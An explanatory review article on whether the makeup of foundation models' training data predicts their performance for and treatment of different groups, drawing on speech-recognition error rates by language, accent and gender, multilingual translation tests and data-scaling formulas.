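# Does the Makeup of Training Data Predict How Foundation Models Treat Different Groups?

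## What the question means and how it can be tested

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many uses. They include the language models behind chatbots, models that draw pictures from written descriptions, and models that transcribe speech. Most of the data come from the internet, which has far more English than Tamil and far more pictures of some kinds of people than of others. Many people believe that these imbalances carry over to the model, so that it works worst for the groups that appear least in its data and repeats the ways those groups are portrayed there.

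Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, summarize the belief as "corpora are the source, models are the inheritors" (a corpus is a body of text a model learns from). They trace it through research published between 2017 and 2023, beginning with Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who showed that statistical patterns in text produce gender and racial associations in a model.

If the makeup of training data predicted a model's treatment of different groups closely enough, a developer or regulator could inspect the data and skip testing the model. This would be very convenient, because testing needs suitable material for every group and can start only after someone has paid for the training. But Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, called the idea that a model merely reflects its dataset a "surprisingly sticky belief" and argued that design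 choices add harm of their own. In the summary of her case given by *Bias in the Machine?*, a paper on AI ethics, fixing the data works only if someone knows in advance which attributes of people matter and has reliable labels for them, and both conditions are rarely met.

Testing is also difficult because outsiders often cannot see the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language-model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for disclosing which languages the data contain, and only three met the one for subject areas. Every model in the sample had publicly available weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so these releases came from the more open developers.

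### The stages of training

The training data of a modern language model consists of several collections, one for each stage of training, and these can be very different from each other. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data for every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures.

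In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of general text. Olmo 3's pretraining data contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, 6.9% from computer code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Removing spam, documents of unsuitable length and documents without English text left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then repeated the pages it rated best, up to seven times. A count of languages on the web would therefore be almost useless for estimating the mix of languages in Olmo 3's data. Pretraining produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any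 particular task.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as the phase between pretraining and post-training. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the purpose of this phase as refining the data mixture, often while teaching the model to handle longer documents. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining volume. Much of this was synthetic data (text written by other models), consisting of maths problems, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning. A little over a quarter came from selected web pages.

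The remaining stages make up post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. The smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.27 million examples, over 70% of them in maths, science and code, and about 4% from a multilingual collection. Other companies' models generated many of the answers. The team also discarded examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". Such filtering could affect how a model talks about countries, and counting web pages would not reveal it.

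Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In the classic version, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people compare several of the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. The Olmo 3 team collected 200,000 pairs for its reasoning models by taking the "better" answer from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model, so these pairs don't record anyone's preferences.

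In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for the good ones. The reward can come from predicted human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The data are mostly problems to attempt, about 100,000 for Olmo 3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", so its results depend on what the model learned in earlier stages. According to the guide, builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training, so the sequence of stages varies from model to model.

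A claim about "the share of group X in the training data" needs to specify a stage of training. Pretraining uses by far the most data, but volume is a poor guide to influence. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, an argument for a predictive science of training, that data used later in training have a larger influence on a model's behaviour. They also warn that preference training can either reduce bias or introduce new biases from the people doing the judging. Bladon and Bent found national preferences in finished models whose base models showed almost none.

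### Share, company and quality

It also needs to specify what "makeup" means, since researchers measure at least three different things under that name.

The simplest measure is a group's share of the training data, which depends on the unit counted. *TokEval* (2026), a project that compares ways of splitting text into tokens, trained models on a mixture in which Russian supplied 18% of the bytes (the units of computer storage) and Tamil 0.1%. Before rounding, the Russian share was 266 times the Tamil share. Counting documents would give different shares, because documents in some languages run longer. Counting bytes also distorts the comparison, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English character, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese one, as Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*. A group's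 share can also change when its amount of data does not. If a developer doubles the size of a dataset without adding any Tamil, Tamil's share halves but the amount of Tamil text stays the same.

Co-occurrence is about the company a group keeps: how often words or images of the group appear together with some other concept. Women and men could each make up half the people in a corpus, with the women mostly near the word "nurse" and the men near "surgeon". A common measure is pointwise mutual information, which Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used to compare stereotyped word pairs with their opposites. For two words x and y it is

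log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ],

where p(x, y) is the probability that they appear together. Suppose that in a million sentences "she" appears in 100,000 and "nurse" in 1,000. If the two had nothing to do with each other, about 100 sentences would contain both. If 300 do, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive. A ratio of 1 gives zero, meaning no association.

The third measure is the quality of the group's data, including whether the labels are right. A collection labelled as a small language may contain much that is not in that language, and Islam and Zaman cite an earlier audit that found mislabelled languages in multilingual web corpora. Labels can also be accurate records of unfair decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applicants, using admission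 files from earlier years. The people who made those earlier decisions were biased against women and applicants of immigrant background. The program reproduced their bias, and adding more women's files with the same decisions would not have helped.

Quality is the hardest of these to measure from the data alone. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-quality example as one that improves the model on the chosen goal, given what the model has already learned. By that definition, the same page can be good for one model and useless for another. In practice, developers estimate quality with automatic scores, which can respond to style. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues report, rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a popular quality filter's classification of about 7% of them.

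### Performance and treatment

One outcome is group performance, which is how accurate or useful a model is for members of a group or in their language. In the best-known example, from 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face classifiers erred on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this gap to training sets built from the faces that were easiest to find. That is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from the outside, so their error rates alone cannot establish it.

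Group treatment is how a model portrays, ranks or decides about people. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". A picture of a CEO can't be simply wrong the way a misheard word can, so anyone measuring treatment has to choose a standard first, such as equal numbers, the proportions in labour statistics, or the same decision when only the name on an application changes. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which changed the output without changing the training data.

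We have less reason to expect a group's share of the training data to predict how a model treats that group than how well it performs on it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) calls the assumption that more data from a group improves performance on that group "prevailing". That assumption at least has an obvious mechanism, since the model gets more practice on data from the group. But extra data could improve or worsen treatment. More text about a minority might weaken a stereotype, or might strengthen it if the text consists largely of crime reports.

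### How close a prediction comes

Researchers usually report the strength of these relationships as a correlation, r, or R². A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. When the formula is a straight line based on one measure, R² equals r squared, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64.

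An R² of 0.64 is a good fit for many scientific purposes, but it is less useful for forecasting how a model will serve a particular group. The typical error that remains, as a fraction of the original spread, is √(1 − R²), which here is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. Suppose error rates across groups have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 10 percentage points. Someone who guessed the average for every group would typically miss by about 10 points, and someone who predicted from the training data would still miss by about 6. Halving the 10-point error takes an R² of 0.75, and cutting it to 1 point takes 0.99.

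These figures describe the groups used to fit the formula, which will usually do somewhat worse on new ones. A wide range can also make the formula look better than it is. When languages differ 266-fold in their share, the contrast between the largest and smallest may produce a high R² even if the formula doesn't help order the languages in between.

### Three senses of "predict"

Suppose that someone reports a strong correlation between makeup and outcome. It could support three quite different claims.

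The first claim is that, within a single model, languages with more training data get better answers. The second is that, when models learn from different data, the one trained on more Tamil is better at Tamil. The third is that if a developer adds Tamil data and changes nothing else, the model's Tamil answers will improve. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows.

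Suppose a model is trained on four languages, and its accuracy in each depends only on the amount of carefully edited training text in that language. By coincidence, exactly half of the text in every language is edited. Accuracy then equals 40 plus the language's percentage share of the training text, with an R² of 1. To improve accuracy in language D, the developer replaces a quarter of language A's text, all of it unedited, with the same amount of unedited text in D.

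| Language | Share before | Edited text, as share of all data | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy the formula predicts | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% |

Doubling D's share does not change its accuracy, because the edited text is the same as before. A researcher who looked only at the retrained model would still find a strong relationship between share and accuracy, with an R² of 0.8. Comparing models might not reveal the problem either, because if other developers' data also happened to be half edited, the old formula would work across all their models.

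In real data, many factors could play the role that editing plays here. Shani and colleagues list several for languages. Many non-Latin scripts take more bytes per character, and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cut them into smaller fragments, so the same training budget covers less content. Languages with very different structures also interfere with each other inside one model. The gaps between languages often shrink when researchers even out these factors, which suggests that a raw correlation with a language's share of the training data partly reflects design choices.

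Which claim matters depends on the use. A regulator who wants a rough forecast for an untested group can use a correlation without a causal explanation, provided that the error is small and the new model resembles the old ones. A buyer choosing between two models needs the correlation to hold across models. A developer who plans to repair a model by changing its data needs the causal claim, which is the claim we know least about. Biderman and colleagues complain that fairness researchers cannot yet say which changes to the data would produce a given outcome. Their test case is an image generator that should show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Setting the proportion of women in the training data to the same figure does not achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

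The cleanest way to study the effect of deliberate changes to training data is to train the same model many times and vary only the data. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 language models built this way. As one data source replaced another in steps, the models' scores on a test of stereotypes rose, fell, rose and fell again, and a model trained on a blend of the two sources scored highest.

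## Speech recognition: hours of audio and error rates

The best-known evidence that the amount of training data predicts group performance comes from speech recognition. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a family of models that turn speech into text. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes training Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts. About 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English. Another 125,000 paired non-English speech with English text, so that the model would also learn to translate. The rest was English.

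The amount of audio varies widely between languages. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 430,000 hours for English, 13,344 for German, 1,066 for Finnish and 21 for Basque.

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate. They line it up with a correct transcript and count the words that the model replaced (S), left out (D) or added (I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

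word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat sat on mat today". It has left out one word and added another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many of them. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, researchers count wrong characters instead (the character error rate).

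### The fit across languages

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on Fleurs, a collection of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages, without training it on any Fleurs recordings. They plotted the logarithm of each language's word error rate against the logarithm of its hours of transcribed training audio. A straight line fitted to these points had an R² of 0.83, and along that line the error rate halves for every 16-fold increase in hours.

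A straight line between two logarithms is a power law, so for h hours the fit has the form

word error rate = c · h^b.

The error rate halves when the hours of audio increase 16-fold, so the exponent b satisfies 16^b = 1/2, which gives b = −log 2 / log 16 = −0.25. The error rate is therefore inversely proportional to the fourth root of the hours. Whisper had 4,333 hours of Turkish and 266 of Norwegian, a ratio of about 16, so the formula predicts twice as many errors in Norwegian as in Turkish. Languages that already have more audio also need more additional hours to halve their errors. Lithuanian, which had 67 hours, would need about 1,000 more, and German would need about 200,000 more.

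With an R² of 0.83, forecasts typically miss by 41% of the original spread. Because the fit is in logarithms, a miss multiplies or divides the forecast. If error rates typically lie a factor of 3 above or below the middle, forecasts would typically be off by a factor of 3^0.41, or about 1.6. A language with a forecast error rate of 20% could easily have an actual rate of 13% or 31%. This is accurate enough to tell a well-served language from a badly served one, but a hospital choosing a dictation system would want a more precise estimate.

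Many of the languages that did much worse than the fit predicted have their own scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the data. Radford and colleagues give Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean as examples. They suggest that such languages may gain less from what the model learns in other languages, that the tokenizer may suit them badly, or that their data may be of a different quality, but they did not test which explanation was right.

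The line compares different languages within one model, so it doesn't show what extra hours would achieve. In a more direct test from the same paper, Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on samples ranging from 0.5% of the data to all of it. A 16-fold increase in total hours, from 3,405 to 54,486, cut the average error rate across the Fleurs languages from 92.4% to 36.4%, considerably more than the halving the fourth-root formula would give. The remaining 12.5-fold increase, to 681,070 hours, lowered it only to 29.2%, where the formula would give 19.4%. A larger model or longer training might have made better use of the full dataset. The data for all the languages grew together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of adding hours in one of them, but the gains from more data clearly did not follow the line that fits the differences between languages.

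### Translation and the Welsh recordings

Hours of training data were a poor predictor of how well a language was translated into English. Radford and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference translation. The R² between a language's hours of translation data and its BLEU score was only 0.24, so the typical error when predicting scores from hours is still 87% as large as when guessing the average for every language.

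Welsh was one of the worst outliers. It scored only 13 BLEU, although it supposedly had 9,000 hours of translation data, the fourth-largest amount and more than French, Spanish or Russian. When the team inspected the data, they found that most of it was English speech with English captions. A language-identification program had mistaken the speech for Welsh. The team normally discarded a recording if its speech and text seemed to be in different languages, but kept it as an example of translation if the text was English. They therefore counted the mislabelled recordings as Welsh-to-English translation, and the 9,000-hour total was more than twice the true figure.

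The same mistake was much less likely to affect the transcription data, where both the speech and the text had to be identified as Welsh. Liang and colleagues list only 73 hours of Welsh there. This double check may be one reason hours of audio predicted transcription performance so much better than translation performance. Radford and colleagues suspect that wrong labels partly explain the low R² for translation.

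### Later tests of the relation

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained 13 open models of similar design, with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. Across the languages in the Fleurs benchmark, hours of training data predicted error rates with an R² of only about 0.5, so predictions typically missed by 71% of the standard deviation. Spelling explains part of the scatter. Spanish and Italian, which are spelled much as they sound, often reached lower error rates with less data than English and French. Error rates also depended on how similar a language's training recordings were to the test recordings.

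Model size was a far better predictor within any one language, with an R² of about 0.95. Going from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters cut the average word error rate from 59% to 45% in the 50 languages with the least data. By Whisper's formula, the same reduction would require about three times as many hours of audio in each language.

Chen and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the model at 1 billion parameters. More hours improved recognition of most languages but worsened it for some, such as Cantonese, which they suspect suffered interference from Chinese. Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving well before the total reached 180,000 hours, but improved a lot when the team added another 180,000 hours from a different source. The variety of the recordings therefore seems to have mattered as well as the amount.

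In OWLS, the R² for translation was about 0.55, roughly the same as for transcription, so translation is not always harder to predict from hours of audio. This fits the suspicion that wrong labels weakened the relation in Whisper, although the two projects tested different languages.

Other retests agree that hours matter but disagree about how regular the relation is. Liang and colleagues tested Whisper on 20 languages from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and again found lower error rates in languages with more hours. However, they kept only languages in the Latin alphabet and dropped those with error rates above 60%. Danish was among the languages that caused problems in their early trials, despite having a fair amount of data, and leaving out such failures makes a trend look more regular than it is.

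*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages. About 90% of those with at least 10 hours of labelled audio met the project's accuracy standard, compared with 34–36% of those with less. In *MoLGE* (2026), which covers 495 languages, the average character error rate was 23.4% for languages with under 10 hours, 15.6% for those with 10 to 50, and 18.0% for those with more than 50. The languages with more than 50 hours may have had harder test recordings, since *MoLGE* combined three quite different collections. Even so, hours of audio seem to predict poor accuracy in languages with almost no data better than they predict differences among the rest.

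### What a little extra data can do

Pretraining hours are also less informative after a model is fine-tuned. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of Whisper for each of 102 languages, using at most about 100 hours of speech per language and often only 10. The median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%, and the languages where Whisper had been weakest improved most. By the 2022 formula, adding 100 hours to a language that had 67 would cut its errors by only about a fifth.

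Some of this gain probably came from training and testing on the same kind of recordings. Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, checked for this in a similar experiment on 50 languages with little data, and found that the median model kept 79% of its improvement on recordings from a different collection. His sample included 12 languages that none of the 28 models he tested is listed as supporting. Every model began with a character error rate of at least 46% on these languages, and after fine-tuning on at most 1,000 short clips per language, the best reached 11.7%. Models of the same design that started from random weights stayed at least 60 points behind, so most of the ability came from speech in other languages. Counting only the hours of audio in the language itself leaves out this contribution. Fine-tuning also raised the median model's character error rate on English,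 Spanish, French and German by 5.7 points.

Singh and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the tokenizer explains Whisper's outliers. They trained a new tokenizer for each language, and its tokens held on average 3.3 times as many characters as Whisper's, and at most 21.7 times as many. Whisper's tokenizer clearly suits many languages badly, but this doesn't show how many of the errors it causes. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) found that the number of different tokens a recogniser uses for a language hardly depends on its training hours, so adding hours may not fix the mismatch.

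Counting how often each speech sound occurs in the training audio may predict recognition better than counting hours. *Hard to Be Heard* (2026) examined individual speech sounds in endangered languages, including Archi and Rutul. Models recognized a sound better the more often it occurred in training. The improvement followed an S-shaped curve, and most sounds reached the steep part at around 100 occurrences. Many sounds that linguists describe as complex were hard for the models mainly because they were rare.

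### Accent, race, gender and age

Error rates also differ widely between speakers of the same language. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers (cited in Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, 2026).

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps in nine more recent models. It used English recordings from Common Voice and from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people in the United States read the same set of prompts. The table gives word error rates for three of the models.

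| Speakers | Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Granite-Speech 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Fair-Speech | 10.2% | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| White | Fair-Speech | 9.4% | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| Asian | Fair-Speech | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.1% |
| Men | Fair-Speech | 9.0% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| Women | Fair-Speech | 6.8% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Men | Common Voice | 11.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Women | Common Voice | 11.1% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
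| Aged 18–22 | Fair-Speech | 5.0% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Aged 46–65 | Fair-Speech | 11.4% | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| Indian accent | Common Voice | 19.0% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| US accent | Common Voice | 7.5% | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. The other gaps were much less consistent across models. People aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3 and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR. Whisper large-v3 also did worse on Indian accents than the much smaller Whisper-small, which had an error rate of 17.6%. Half of large-v3's errors on Indian accents were added words, many of them in repetition loops. It also sometimes replaced what the speaker said with something more ordinary, such as transcribing "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

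The gender gap can change direction between tests of the same model. On Fair-Speech, Whisper-small had a word error rate of 15.3% for men and 8.5% for women. On audiobook recordings, *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) measured 9.1% for men and 11.7% for women. The model's training data was the same in both tests, so the share of women in it cannot predict both results. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) also found no consistent gender gap across four collections, using models that write down sounds rather than words. Recording conditions may explain some of the variation. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, mentions that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

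### Changing the share of women in training

Women make up about 35% of speakers in French radio and television. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) found that a recogniser trained on such broadcasts did worse on women, but that on-air speaking experience could offset this where there was enough data. The women and men in these recordings also had different roles, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of women's smaller share.

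The same team then ran a controlled experiment with LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021, *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*). They trained models from scratch on three sets of 3,816 books, of which women had read 30%, 50% or 70%, and on smaller sets of 2,671 books read only by men or only by women. ElGhazaly and colleagues later fine-tuned Whisper-small on 11 sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings, raising the share of women from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The table lists the word error rates at the shares both teams tested. ElGhazaly and colleagues used a harder test set, so the rates can be meaningfully compared only within each experiment.

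| Women's share of training recordings | From scratch: women | From scratch: men | Fine-tuned Whisper: women | Fine-tuned Whisper: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

When Garnerin and colleagues trained models from scratch, recognition was much worse for a gender left out of the training data entirely. The effect was modest when each gender made up between 30% and 70% of the data. Across that range, the gap in error rates between men and women shrank from 2.6 points to 1.3, and the error rate for men was the same with 1,145 books read by men as with 2,671. The choice of individual speakers mattered about as much as their gender. Two training sets that were both half women, but contained different readers, gave average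 error rates of 9.3% and 7.7%.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the relation almost disappears. Across all 11 mixtures, a linear fit on women's share of the data has an R² of about 0.13 for the gap between women's and men's error rates, and practically zero for women's own error rate. Fine-tuning on men alone lowered the error rate for women from 11.7% to 8.5%, presumably because pretraining had already included many women's voices and the model mainly needed to adapt to audiobooks. ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that a wide range of voice pitch may matter more than the gender ratio.

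With only 33 test speakers, some of the variation is probably due to chance. Repeating the training can also change these numbers a lot. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned one speech model six times on the same 460 hours, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. The error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between runs. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it. Garnerin and colleagues, who trained from scratch, found no significant difference between three seeds, so the problem may be worse for some methods.

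Changing the model can also widen a gap while the training data stays the same. Kolluri and colleagues built a recogniser around Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound, and removed some of its 32 layers to reduce the computation it needed. Removing eight layers increased the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. They used a single seed, but the increase is more than twice the spread that Ginjala and colleagues found between seeds.

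### Groups compared with languages

A group's share of the speakers therefore predicts these gaps much less well than hours of audio predict the gaps between languages. One reason is that the shares vary much less than the hours. Whisper had over 600 times as much German as Basque, whereas going from 30% to 70% women multiplies the number of women's recordings by only 2.3. Under the fourth-root formula, that increase would lower women's error rate by 19%, and Garnerin and colleagues observed a 12% drop. The matching decrease in men's recordings would raise men's error rate by 24%, but they observed no change. Another reason is that men and women who speak the same language use the same words and spelling and mostly the same sounds, so a model can learn most of what it needs for one group from the other.

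The formula gives absurd results for some of the racial gaps. Whisper large-v3 made 2.8 times as many errors for White speakers as for Asian speakers. If hours alone explained this, the training data would need about 66 times as much English from Asian speakers as from White speakers. For Qwen3-ASR's gap between Black and White speakers, the formula requires about 84 times as much speech from White speakers as from Black speakers. That is less absurd. Under-representation may well contribute to this gap, but the calculation can't establish that it does.

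Checking whether a group's hours of audio predict its error rate would require knowing who is speaking in the training data, and this information is usually missing. The published breakdown of Whisper's audio is by language. LibriSpeech records only the reader's gender. Common Voice volunteers can optionally state their accent, gender and age, but 2,333 of the 16,398 English test recordings (14%) carry an accent label. Fair-Speech has much fuller information about speakers, but researchers use it for testing, so it cannot be used to find out whose voices a model was trained on. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of nine models could not fully separate the effects of model design from differences in training data.

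## Written languages: share of text and quality of answers

Text-based language models show a similar pattern to speech models. The most recent evidence on finished models comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a paper from the language-services company RWS. It tested 53 models in 30 languages, ranging from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The models came from most of the large developers and were released between May 2024 and June 2026.

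The main test uses round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. Three language models from different companies compare the two English versions and rate how much of the meaning was preserved, and the team converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The test uses the same English sentences for every language, so the scores are comparable across languages. Three professional linguists also rated 300 of the pairs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the three models. The method can miss a poor translation if translating back into English corrects the errors, and it doesn't test translation between two languages other than English.

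The team compared each language's average score with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The table gives both figures for some of the languages at the extremes and for Maltese, the clearest exception.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Average translation score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
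| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across the 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the share was 0.86. It was about as strong among the ten Indo-European languages (0.86) as among the other 19 (0.84), so it isn't just a contrast between European languages and the rest. The R² is 0.74, so predictions of a language's score from its share typically miss by about half the standard deviation of the scores.

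At either end of the table, share is a poor guide to which language scores higher. Portuguese has less than half the share of German and scores slightly higher, and Guarani has about ten times the share of Fijian and scores almost the same. Maltese is much further from the pattern. A straight line drawn from Fijian to German rises by about 0.12 for every tenfold increase in share, which would put Maltese at about 0.47. Maltese actually scores as high as the line predicts for a language with around 150 times as many pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which brings professionally translated documents and long-term investment in language technology. A count of web pages gives no extra weight to either.

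The gap between languages also shrank by about 30% over the period the models cover. The average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages with the weakest presence online, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the best-resourced group. The starting point is uncertain because the set contains few models from before 2025. The best recent models score about 0.74 on the low-resource languages. On the line from Fijian to German, a rise of 0.18 corresponds to a roughly 30-fold increase in share. It is unlikely that all ten languages grew that much on the web in two years, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes in how developers build models.

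One such change, having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, requires no new training data. Many recent models can do this. When the team compared the same models with and without reasoning, reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, by 0.05 on average.

Models that translate well don't always judge grammar well. In a second test, the models had to say whether a sentence contained an error. The team scored them with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The best model reached 0.36 and the median was −0.02. The test was hard by design, because linguists had chosen sentences that fooled at least two of five models during development. When the team retested some models on more ordinary errors, those models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Each language also had its own set of sentences, selected to be as hard as possible, so we can't tell from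 the scores whether models know German grammar better than Fijian grammar. The ranking of models also depended on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak on the grammar test, and the Mistral models were the other way round.

### Common Crawl as a stand-in

Researchers use Common Crawl as a stand-in for training data because the developers of leading models rarely disclose which languages they trained on. This is reasonable because many training datasets start from Common Crawl, but developers' filtering can leave a very different mix of languages, as it did for Olmo 3.

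The page counts also contain errors. A program identifies the language of each page, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Speaker numbers would not be a better guide. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but only 0.01% of the pages, because much of the Philippine web is in English.

The analysis also uses a single crawl from 2026 as a proxy for every model's training data. The correlation of 0.86 therefore links a language's presence on the web to the average performance of 53 models, and can't explain why one model handles Quechua better than another. Languages with more web text also tend to have other advantages, such as commercial demand and attention from developers. According to Burkert and colleagues, every leading developer does dedicated post-training for Korean and Arabic, but not for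 Czech or Indonesian, which have more web pages. Some of the apparent effect of pretraining text may therefore come from post-training.

### Counting effective data

To find out what the text itself contributes, researchers need to train models on known mixtures. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) did this in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They used a public dataset covering more than 400 languages and measured results in 48 of them.

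Their outcome is test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. Their formula for the loss in a given language, the target language, is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the effective amount of data, D, does. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from the training runs. For English-only models, they estimated β at 0.41, so doubling the data reduces the third term by about a quarter.

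The new part of the formula is the way it counts effective data:

D = S(target) + τ₁·S(language 1) + τ₂·S(language 2) + τ₃·S(language 3) + τ₀·S(all other text).

Text in the target language counts in full. Three other languages each get their own weight, τ, for how much a token in that language helps with the target. All remaining text shares a single weight. The formula worked best with the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in the training mixtures, rather than with its closest relatives.

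S is a discount for repetition. A developer with little text in a language often shows it to the model several times, and each pass teaches the model less than the one before. If U is the amount of distinct text and the model reads T tokens in total, S equals T during the first pass. After that,

S = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) / λ],

where λ controls how fast the value of repetition fades.

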